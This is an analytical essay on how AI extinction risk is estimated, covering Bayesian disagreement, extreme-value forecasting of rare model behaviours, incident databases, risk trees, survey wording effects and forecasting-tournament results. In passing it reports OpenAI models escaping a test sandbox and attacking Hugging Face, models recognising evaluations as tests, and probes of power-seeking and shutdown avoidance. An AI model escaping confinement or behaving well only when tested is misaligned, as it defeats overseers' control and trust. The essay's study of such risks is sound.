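The test results bring the two observers' estimates much closer together, while the quiet years barely change them. In the essay's terms, the chance of catastrophe is only "partially identified", a phrase from the econometrician Charles Manski. The data limit it to a wide range, and a person's prior determines where in that range their estimate falls.

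Even after results that point to safety, the observers still disagree by enough to matter for comparisons with asteroids. Their estimates end up a tenth of a percentage point apart, but the pessimist's is still about 100 times the sceptic's. Ord puts the asteroid risk at 1 in a million, so the sceptic would judge AI to be 10 times as dangerous as asteroids, and the pessimist 1,000 times.

The essay argues that averaging over many models, including moderate ones, instead of choosing between two extremes would not settle the disagreement, because the weights in the average also depend on a person's framework. It uses a formal version of Occam's razor, in which each extra bit needed to describe a model halves its prior probability. A model with a short description in one framework may have a long one in another. Suppose high-risk models give a 90% chance of doom and low-risk models give 1%.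 If one framework makes the high-risk models ten bits shorter, it favours them by 1,024 to 1, and the average is 89.9%. If another gives the low-risk models the same advantage, the average is 1.1%.

The ten-bit difference is invented, and the essay doesn't measure one for any real pair of views. The theorem it relies on sets only an upper limit on how far two frameworks can differ, so it can't show that they differ by much. The essay's main illustration is also imprecise. It contrasts Yudkowsky, who likened advanced AI to an incoming asteroid, with Bostrom, who likened it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. But Bostrom takes the chance of catastrophe as an input and considers values from 1% to 99%, as the essay acknowledges in a footnote.

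### When quiet years do count

The essay overstates its case in claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI would never outweigh people's priors. This is true only if the model that predicts disaster allows it to be delayed indefinitely. Under a model with a 10% risk in every decade, the probability of a thousand years without disaster is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. A pessimist who started with 50% confidence in that model would end with about 0.003%. A prediction that AI will almost certainly kill everyone by 2036 is even easier to test. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is much harder to test, because a decade without disaster would be unsurprising even if the figure were right.

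The essay also assumes an ideal reasoner who has already worked through every argument. Real people haven't, so they can change their minds without new data. Gowers writes that until recently he worried more about climate change than about AI, and that specialists already had replies to his arguments against AI risk. Reading those replies made him take the risk more seriously, though he remains too uncertain to argue for a particular position.

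Another difficulty is that an existential catastrophe is defined in terms of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and no observation can confirm that the loss is permanent, since humanity might recover later. Extinction, as the XPT defines it, largely avoids this problem.

### Agreeing beforehand what an event would mean

The essay's remedy is for rival camps to agree on something that would have to happen before a catastrophe, and on which way it should move their estimates. One of its examples is an AI system that acquires $100 million of illicit computing resources by itself. Suppose the sceptic and the pessimist agree that the chance of this within five years is 60% in the doomed model and 6% in the safe one. If it happens, the sceptic's probability for the doomed model rises from 1% to 9.2%, and the pessimist's rises from 50% to 91%. If it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 40/94,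 and their probabilities fall to 0.43% and 30%. Five years without the event would then be evidence against the doomed model, because both agree that the event is more likely in that model.

Without an agreement like this, the same event can push people further apart. The essay gives the example of a new model that finds many zero-day exploits, which are ways to attack software through flaws its makers don't know about. Pessimists conclude that AI's abilities are outrunning human control, while sceptics expect the scare to bring regulation and more work on safety. If the pessimist thinks the news is twice as likely in a doomed world as in a safe one, and the sceptic thinks it is half as likely, their estimates of the chance of doom move to 67% and 0.5%.

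Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of their confinement during an internal test of hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that many people called it a "warning shot", although the immediate harm was limited. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called it a turning point. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first treated the attack mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The escape is evidence that existing controls can fail, but it may also lead developers to improve them. Whether it should raise or lower an estimate of the risk of extinction depends partly on how they respond.

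Alignment tests, which check whether an AI system behaves as its developers intend, can distinguish between the two models only if a dangerous system would probably fail. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 classified some traditional evaluations as tests almost 100% of the time, compared with 5.4% for real user traffic. A dangerous system that recognised a test and behaved well would pass as reliably as a safe one, so a pass would have a likelihood ratio near 1. A failure would be more informative if safe systems rarely fail.

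### Predicting rare behaviour from small samples

AI researchers have a way to extrapolate from small samples to events they haven't seen. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while the public sends it billions. A model can give different answers to the same query, so in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer will show some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They either sample many answers or calculate the chance from the probabilities the model assigns to words.

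Much of the danger comes from the few worst queries, so the method focuses on those, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and assume that the highest scores follow a standard pattern, the Gumbel tail. The worst query's score should then rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

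Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the straight line implies that it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 should then have a probability of 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel method on versions of Anthropic's Claude, using queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so the other 28% of predictions must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average,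 a factor of about 3,000. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

The researchers also gave Claude multiple-choice questions in which it could choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Predictions of its worst responses were off by 5 percentage points on average. A model's answers about invented scenarios may be a poor guide to what it would do when it can act.

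The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, and both used queries from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when attackers adapt or when people find new uses for a model. The magnitude-frequency relation for asteroids also runs from small events to large ones, whereas the curve for AI runs from common failures to rare failures of the same kind. Extending the AI curve to a trillion queries would help a developer predict how often a model gives dangerous instructions. Estimating the risk of extinction would also require the chance that somebody uses those instructions successfully, the number of deaths that follow, and the behaviour of future systems that nobody can yet test.

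OpenAI has compared its forecasts with what happened after release. Its researchers replayed past conversations with a new model, and for GPT-5.4 they recorded in advance how often they expected 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Across several releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but the largest errors were roughly ten times as big. The method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would still occur 5,000 times.

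Newer methods can estimate the probability of rarer behaviours with fewer queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, then reweights them to match the original. This can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a rare event into likelier steps, so that three steps of 10% each give 1 in 1,000. They applied this to excessively long and repetitive answers, and warn that their results hold for an artificial set of prompts and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

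### Counting incidents

Incident databases record harm outside the laboratory. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news stories, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that raw counts like these depend on how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. The count rose by 55%, but if use had doubled and reporting habits had stayed the same, harm per use would have fallen by 22%.

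The counts also depend on where editors look. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes a cluster of new entries from Kosovo that came from a deliberate search through local reporting, and warns readers not to treat such clusters as evidence of how often incidents happen. The OECD, whose monitor lists about 17,600 incidents and hazards, notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) rules out using any of its counts to estimate how common incidents are.

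One entry can also represent one harm or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2025 entries represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms because some described large groups of users.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) uses Manski's bounds, which give a range of possible answers that widens as the share of unreported incidents grows. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Their rule is for incident trends, but Freitas-Groff's starting range for AI extinction, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, would far exceed that limit.

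Even a complete record of AI incidents would be far from enough to estimate the probability of extinction. More than half of the 148 entries that Atherton describes concern scams, political influence campaigns, sexual imagery, or errors in legal and other formal records. Small and large asteroids follow the same laws of motion, but nobody has shown that the frequency of deepfake scams can be used to estimate the chance of losing control over AI.

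### Breaking a disaster into steps

Nuclear engineers also had few disasters to count, so they divided an accident into steps they could estimate separately. This approach, called probabilistic risk assessment, had its first large application in the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). An event tree starts with a failure, such as a coolant leak, and follows the success or failure of each safeguard. A fault tree works backwards from the accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

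Suppose a leak has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and two safeguards each fail once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, the chance of an accident is 1 in 10 million a year. If a shared fault makes the second safeguard fail half the time when the first has failed, the chance is 1 in 200,000, or 50 times as high. Jackson and colleagues find that most current models of AI risk assume independence, usually without good reason. That could be a serious error for AI, because a system that can deceive one monitor may well be able to deceive another.

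Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways nobody anticipated. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) therefore proposes a structured search through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the world. Assessors trace how each could lead to harm and place the risks in broad bands instead of calculating exact probabilities from past failures.

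Other researchers do estimate the risk numerically. In one method that Jackson and colleagues describe, modellers break the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. They start from historical attacks and ask experts how much AI changes each quantity, given its scores on hacking tests. A computer simulation then combines the answers into a range for annual damage. Historical attacks are becoming a less reliable baseline because it is increasingly hard to find ones that did not involve AI. Still, modellers have to state their assumptions, so a sceptic and a pessimist could find out which step they disagree about.

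Jackson and colleagues cover cyberattacks, attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and some ways of losing control of AI, but do not offer a complete model for any of them. California's Senate Bill 53, which they cite, defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as the 50 in that threshold. A model of extinction would need further steps, such as estimating the chance that AI systems defeat every attempt to stop them and the chance that no group of survivors holds out. Modellers have no incidents or experiments to draw on for those steps.

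## How example risks and answer formats change people's estimates

When a risk model has no incidents or experiments to draw on, someone has to supply a number from judgement. That number depends partly on what the person believes about AI, but also on which other numbers they have just seen and on the answer format. In one survey, changing the example risks and the answer format together lowered the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by a factor of 600,000.

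### Car accidents, electrocution and anchoring

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) measured how an example risk affects people's estimates of other risks. They recruited 74 people through a student newspaper and told 40 of them that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were roughly correct. Everyone then estimated the yearly deaths from 40 other causes.

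The people who had seen the car figure gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. The table shows the geometric means for five of the causes, which the researchers calculated after leaving out four people with extreme answers.

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate after seeing 50,000 car deaths | Estimate after seeing 1,000 electrocutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
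| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

One group's starting figure was 50 times the other's, but their estimates typically differed by a factor of only about 2. Both groups overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, so the higher figure made the estimate for botulism less accurate and the estimate for diabetes more accurate.

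The usual explanation is anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman report that people who see a number often start from it and tend to adjust too little. In the best-known demonstration, a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65. People said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

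The number on the wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations, but the number of car deaths gives people some sense of the scale of deaths in America, so it was reasonable to make some use of it. Lichtenstein and colleagues therefore say only that anchoring may explain the gap between their groups. Every group was given a starting figure, so nobody can tell whether the car figure raised estimates, the electrocution figure lowered them, or both.

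Warning people about bias did little good. In a later experiment, the same researchers showed participants earlier wrong answers and asked for better ones. Participants who were also told how news coverage and vivid memories distort such judgements improved on 53.8% of the answers, compared with 52.4% for those who weren't. The warning was about memory and the media, not anchors, but the result is a reason to doubt that telling readers not to be swayed by the asteroid figure would work.

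A benchmark can also mislead when people misjudge its risk. The participants thought floods killed more people than asthma, but asthma killed nine times as many. Anyone who asks people whether AI is more dangerous than a familiar hazard should therefore state how often that hazard kills.

### The "1 in X" survey

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 912 college graduates some of the questions it had asked forecasters in the XPT. The graduates, answering in percentages, gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures were between those of the tournament's superforecasters and its experts.

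FRI then surveyed the same sample again with a different method. It showed people ten events with known probabilities, including tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), before asking them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | Lower by a factor of |
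|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The median respondent now thought human extinction this century less likely than a random newborn's chance of becoming president.

A drop this large reverses the comparison with asteroids. Ord's estimate of 1 in a million per century is about 1 in 1.3 million over the 78 years to 2100. Using the percentage answers, extinction from AI is about 26,000 times as likely as ruin by an asteroid or comet. Using the "1 in X" answers, ruin by an asteroid or comet is about 23 times as likely as extinction from AI. A journalist could report either result as the view of the American public.

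People gave the lower answers after seeing some real probabilities, but that doesn't necessarily make those answers more accurate. An estimate of 1 in 15 million for extinction from every cause is only about a twelfth of Ord's figure for asteroids and comets alone. If Ord is roughly right about asteroids, and such a disaster would usually mean extinction, then the second set of answers is too low.

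The median estimate for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. A ratio of two medians is a crude measure, but it suggests that people kept roughly the same view of AI's share of the danger while their estimates of the total danger changed greatly. So checking whether someone's answers in one format are consistent with each other won't reveal how the format affected them.

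FRI's Ezra Karger described a further test in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an 80,000 Hours interview from September 2024. When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list of examples, several respondents chose the lowest remaining number. Karger thinks these respondents may be badly calibrated for small probabilities, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, neither 1 in 30 million nor the number that replaced it is an estimate in the ordinary sense.

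### Separating the examples from the format

FRI changed the examples and the answer format at the same time, so its results can't show which of them lowered the estimates. The survey filled only two of the four possible combinations:

| Extinction from AI by 2100 | Answer in percentages | Answer as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 2% | no data |
| Ten examples | no data | 1 in 30 million |

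Because the answers span so many orders of magnitude, it makes sense to work with their logarithms. Let *E* be 1 if people see the examples and 0 if they don't, and let *F* be 1 for the "1 in X" format and 0 for percentages. Then

log₁₀(estimate) = *a* + *bE* + *cF* + *dEF*

Here *b* is the effect of the examples alone, *c* is the effect of the format alone, and *d* is any extra effect of combining them. The first survey gives *a* = log₁₀(0.02) = −1.70. The second gives *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* = −7.48. So the three effects add up to −5.78, and any split among them fits the data.

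If the answer format caused the whole difference, people who saw no examples but answered as "1 in X" would say 1 in 30 million, and people who saw the examples but answered in percentages would still say 2%. If the examples caused the whole difference, those two answers would be swapped. If the format and the examples contributed equally and independently, each would lower the estimate by a factor of about 775, and both of these untested groups would say roughly 1 in 39,000.

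An experimenter could fill those cells by randomly assigning each person to one of the four combinations and asking them only once. FRI asked the same people twice, which may have suggested to some of them that their first answer was wrong. That is a third possible cause of the drop. A fifth group could see only common events, such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident over a lifetime (1 in 100), and answer as "1 in X". If those examples raised estimates far above what people say without any, they would be influencing the answers, whatever they also taught people about probability.

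The study closest to this experiment, Persoskie and Downs's *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015), asked people to estimate unlikely but ordinary hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000", with and without other risks for comparison. The scale strongly affected the size of the estimates. Comparison risks did not reduce that effect, but they tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events. In terms of the equation, *b* and *c* both seem real and *d* seems small, so both changes probably contributed to FRI's result. However, neither of those scales is a percentage, and extinction has no death statistics that could show which answers were too high.

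Examples can help someone who has little idea of the answer. Karger asked the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that lightning kills about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez reasoned that stings must be more dangerous and raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the actual figure of about 1 in 50,000.

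But it wasn't entirely clear whether Karger had asked about a year or a lifetime. Lichtenstein and colleagues list 48 deaths a year from venomous bites and stings among 205 million Americans, or 1 in 4.3 million a year, so the first guess was fine as a yearly figure. The lightning example may have helped partly by clarifying which period Karger meant. Karger doesn't claim that examples improve forecasts on average. Pavel Atanasov was leading a larger experiment to test whether they do, using questions with known answers, and its early results suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate estimates of low probabilities.

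### Why percentages may push estimates up

The answers in percentages deserve no more trust than the others. Chances below 1% have to be written as decimals, so somebody who thinks the chance is 1 in 30 million has to write 0.0000033%. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies over percentages for chances below 1% for this reason. People also see percentages mostly in weather forecasts and election coverage, where the numbers are usually between about 5% and 95%. A person who means "very unlikely" may therefore give a number near 5%.

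Karger's example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. In Karger's retelling, Khan was asked on a New York Times podcast for the chance that AI causes human extinction, and claimed to be an optimist. Asked whether that meant zero, Khan said no, "Maybe like 15%." That is higher than Ord's estimate, even though Ord's covers more than extinction.

Errors near zero are also lopsided. Someone who believes the risk is 1 in a million can understate it by at most 1 in a million, but can overstate it by several percentage points without noticing. This matters most for averages. If 99 people say 1 in a million and one person says 10%, the average is about 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, which none of them believes. A median avoids that problem, but it doesn't correct a bias that most respondents share.

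Some people round down instead. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the XPT's forecasts, found that some participants, most of them superforecasters, had entered a risk of exactly zero. Its author supposes they meant that the risk was astronomically low, and left the zeros out of the averages. Morris (2023) writes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat a tiny probability as if it were zero, but give it too much weight once somebody asks them to think about it. If so, every survey about extinction raises people's estimates somewhat by asking the question.

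The "1 in X" format has its own faults. A bigger X means a smaller risk, so some readers wrongly take 1 in 700 to be more likely than 1 in 500. Respondents can also add zeros very easily. 1 in 30 million takes only three more zeros to type than 1 in 30,000, and a respondent who means "practically impossible" may not intend a thousandfold difference.

### Whether experts are less affected

When Karger gave the interview, FRI had not yet tried the second method on experts or superforecasters. It is reasonable to expect a smaller effect on them, because many of the experts had settled views on AI before the tournament began, and superforecasters are used to turning beliefs into numbers. But even a much smaller effect could be very large. If the experts' estimate moved a third as far as the public's on a logarithmic scale, it would drop by a factor of 84, from 3% to about 1 in 2,800.

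The wording of a question can change AI researchers' forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey of AI researchers about when AI would reach various milestones. Some questions gave a probability and asked for the year by which the milestone would be that likely. Others gave a number of years and asked for the probability. Someone who thinks a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached by a certain year should give matching answers to both, but the researchers' answers differed systematically on every prediction question. The survey team averaged the two versions, which helps only if their biases run in opposite directions. Because the questions were about timing, the results don't show how much the format would change an estimate of extinction risk.

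Some XPT participants suspected that anchoring had affected the forecasts. The background material for the question on AI extinction included Ord's 10% and a similar estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. One participant, who had put the risk at 22%, thought many others had treated those figures as the extreme pessimists' view and hadn't wanted to go above them. Another reader noticed that four of the seven earlier estimates in the material were exactly 5%, and suspected that this had kept the experts' estimates close to 5%.

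A ceiling at 10% would make the tournament's estimates too low, while a pull towards 5% would raise the estimate of anyone who started at 1 in 10,000. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, so at least half of them gave estimates far below 5%. One of the seven earlier estimates was even lower, at 0.05%, which may have made it easier for them to do so. Other people's estimates are also evidence as well as anchors, since a forecaster who knows little about AI has some reason to move towards the estimates of those who know more. To distinguish anchoring from a reasonable response to evidence, the organisers could have given half of the participants the arguments without the numbers.

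### Where a risk sits on a ladder

Printed comparisons often take the form of a risk ladder, a chart that ranks risks from lowest at the bottom to highest at the top. IMI PROTECT's *An example of risk ladder* reproduces one that matches each level of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, with a number of cigarettes smoked per day. Few people know what a picocurie of radon per litre means, but most have some idea of the danger of smoking. Smokers and non-smokers may see that danger differently, however, so the same rung can mean different things to them.

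The position of a risk on the ladder also matters. Sandman, Weinstein and Miller (1994), in *High Risk or Low*, asked homeowners in New Jersey to imagine a certain level of radon or asbestos in their homes and to read a brochure explaining the risk. Some brochures showed that level a quarter of the way up the ladder and others three-quarters of the way up. Homeowners felt more threatened by the same danger when it appeared higher on the ladder.

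Anyone who draws a risk ladder for AI has to choose where it starts and stops. On a ladder that rises by equal multiples from 1 in 100 million to 10%, a 1% risk is six-sevenths of the way up. On one that rises the same way from 0.1% to 90%, it is only about a third of the way up. Including asteroids therefore makes an AI estimate look higher, and including Russian roulette makes it look lower, even if every number on the ladder is right. The homeowners were reacting to a risk that somebody else had measured, so their responses are evidence about how people read AI estimates, and only indirectly about how people make them.

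### Answer bins

Some surveys ask people to choose from a list of ranges. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Audience members estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by choosing one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median beforehand was in the 40% to 60% range. AI researchers who were asked almost the same question in a 2023 survey could write any number, and their median was 5%.

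Only one of the seven ranges, labelled "very unlikely or impossible", was below 5%, so people who believed 4% and people who believed 1 in 30 million had to tick the same box. The analysis then counted both answers as 2.5%, which is 750,000 times the lower estimate. The middle range was labelled "roughly a coin flip", which may attract people who have no idea. A list with a dozen choices below 10% and two above 90% would instead hint that the risk is low.

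Kestin and Soares don't attribute the whole gap to the ranges, and it would be wrong to do so. Their audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, they asked people to assume that AI development would go largely unimpeded, and more than two years had passed since the researchers answered. Before the talk, 57% of the matched group put the risk at 40% or more, though they could have ticked a lower range. Measuring how much of the gap is due to the format would require giving half of an audience the ranges and the other half a blank line.

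The answer ranges exaggerated the rise in the median after the talk. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median could take only seven values, the midpoints of the ranges, so a modest shift in opinion moved it by 20 percentage points.

Wide ranges also lose information that good forecasters have. The psychologist Barbara Mellers, who has studied large numbers of geopolitical forecasts, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that scales with too few categories make forecasts less accurate, and that the loss falls on the most accurate forecasters. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman added that precision helped most with very rare events, such as mass atrocities. Those events still happened often enough for the forecasts to be scored. FRI has said it wants to test whether anybody can reliably tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million for an event that has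 never happened.

### A procedure for asking

Every way of asking affects people's estimates, but a survey team can show how its method affects them. The steps below assume that the team is asking for the chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next hundred years.

1. Define the event and the period, and say how few survivors count as extinction. Otherwise some people will estimate the chance of mass death instead.

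2. Ask for an estimate before showing any other number, and keep it. Without it, nobody can measure what the benchmarks did.

3. Show benchmarks on both sides of the plausible range, each with its probability. Dice and coins are useful because nobody disputes their odds and they have no connection with disaster. The natural hazards in this list are chances of the event itself, which most people would probably survive.

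| Benchmark | As "1 in X" | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on one coin flip | 1 in 2 | 50% |
| A six on one die | 1 in 6 | 17% |
| Two sixes on two dice | 1 in 36 | 2.8% |
| A magnitude 8 eruption in the next century | 1 in 170 | 0.6% |
| Ten heads in a row | 1 in 1,024 | 0.1% |
| Impact of an undiscovered asteroid above 1 km in the next century | 1 in 130,000 | 0.0008% |
| Twenty-four heads in a row | 1 in 17 million | 0.000006% |

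4. Ask whether the event is more or less likely than a benchmark near the middle, then move up or down the list. Morris mentions comparisons of this kind as a method FRI might try. Three of them are enough to place an answer between two neighbouring rows. Stan Pinsent, in a comment on the same post, suggested settling the order of magnitude first and narrowing it down afterwards.

5. Get the final number in both formats, with half of the respondents starting in percentages and half as "1 in X". If a person's two answers are far apart, show them side by side and ask which one to keep.

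6. Check the answer against others that it should fit. The chance of extinction from AI can't be higher than the chance of extinction from all causes, or lower for a longer period than for a shorter one. The respondent can also estimate the chance that superhuman AI arrives, the chance that people then lose control of it, and the chance that everyone dies as a result, and multiply the three.

Suppose somebody starts at 2%. Using the list, they judge extinction from AI to be less likely than a magnitude 8 eruption but more likely than ten heads in a row, and settle on 1 in 500, or 0.2%. They then estimate the separate steps at 80%, 5% and 10%, which multiply to 0.4%. The two results differ by a factor of 2, and the original 2% now looks like a way of saying "small", though the survey team should still publish that first answer.

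Splitting the estimate into separate steps can also mislead. If people answer close to 50% whenever a step is unfamiliar, a chain of six such steps will give about 1.6% whatever the subject, so a short chain is safer. The benchmarks may also lower people's estimates, as they seem to have done in FRI's follow-up. The team can test this by leaving the two lowest rows off the list for half of the respondents. If the median is 1 in 1,000 for that half and 1 in 100,000 for the rest, the estimates mostly reflect the list, and the team should publish both medians with the examples each group saw.

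## What forecasters said about AI, nuclear war, disease and natural hazards

Participants in the XPT gave plain percentages, without a list of benchmarks like this one. The 3% chance of extinction from AI used in earlier comparisons was one of the results. The tournament is still better for comparing hazards than a collection of separate estimates, because the same people judged different hazards with the same dates and definitions. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that he had found no systematic attempt to do this before FRI's.

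### How the tournament worked

FRI recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of whom worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or climate. Everyone answered the main questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection of 45 shorter-term questions on topics such as the cost of training AI systems.

Each person first gave estimates alone. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams, before FRI mixed the two groups so that they could argue with each other. In the fourth and final stage, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to weigh the benefits of research against its dangers.

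For questions with answers by 2030, FRI set money aside to reward accuracy under a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives people the best expected result if they report what they believe. A common example charges a penalty equal to the square of the error. If someone believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, the expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

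which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. With rare events, though, misreporting costs almost nothing. Someone who believes 3% and says 0.38% adds only 0.0007 to the expected penalty, on a scale where the worst penalty is 1.

Another problem is that nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction by 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback comes so slowly. For dates after 2030, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other superforecasters and experts will say. In an earlier experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people who tried to match superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. But that experiment used short-run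 questions with known answers. FRI also gave cash prizes to people whose teammates found their arguments most useful. The medians it published for the XPT are mostly of people's own estimates, for which it paid nothing.

### What superforecasters expected by 2100

Rose Hadshar, writing with FRI, lists the superforecasters' medians. The last column divides the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe.

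| Hazard | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Other natural hazards | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

"Other natural hazards" covers asteroid impacts, solar flares and anything else that people don't cause, except natural diseases. Comparing this row with a figure for all natural risks therefore requires adding the risk from natural diseases.

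Superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI five times as likely to kill nearly everyone. The last column shows roughly why. If AI killed a tenth of humanity, they seem to have thought there was about a one in five chance that it would kill nearly everyone, compared with one in fifty for nuclear war. In the team discussions, sceptics objected that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to go to the effort of killing them. In a nuclear war, nobody would have any reason to kill them, and a natural disease tends to spare isolated people.

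These ratios are rough because the person with the median estimate for extinction may not be the person with the median for catastrophe. Suppose three people put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and the chance of extinction at 0.9%, 0.01% and 0.1% respectively. Dividing the medians gives 5%, but the three people's own ratios are 90%, 0.5% and 1%, with a median of 1%. The five extinction medians also add up to only 0.47%, less than half the 1% for extinction from any cause, which FRI asked about separately.

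Ord's estimate of extinction risk from AI is 100 times as high as his estimate for nuclear war and 1,000 times as high as his estimate for natural hazards. For superforecasters, the ratios are 5 and 88. Hadshar therefore overstates their agreement in writing that both put the risk from AI roughly ten times above that from nuclear war, and the risk from nuclear war ten times above that from natural hazards.

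The comparison also depends heavily on the date. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030, then eight years away, at 0.0001% from AI and 0.0004% from natural hazards such as asteroids, which is four times as high. But they thought AI was 21 times as likely as natural hazards to cause extinction by 2050, and 88 times as likely by 2100.

### Experts against superforecasters

The experts in the next table are specialists in the hazard concerned, except in the rows for any cause, which include all the experts.

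| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction, nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction, engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Extinction, other natural hazards | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 0.9 |
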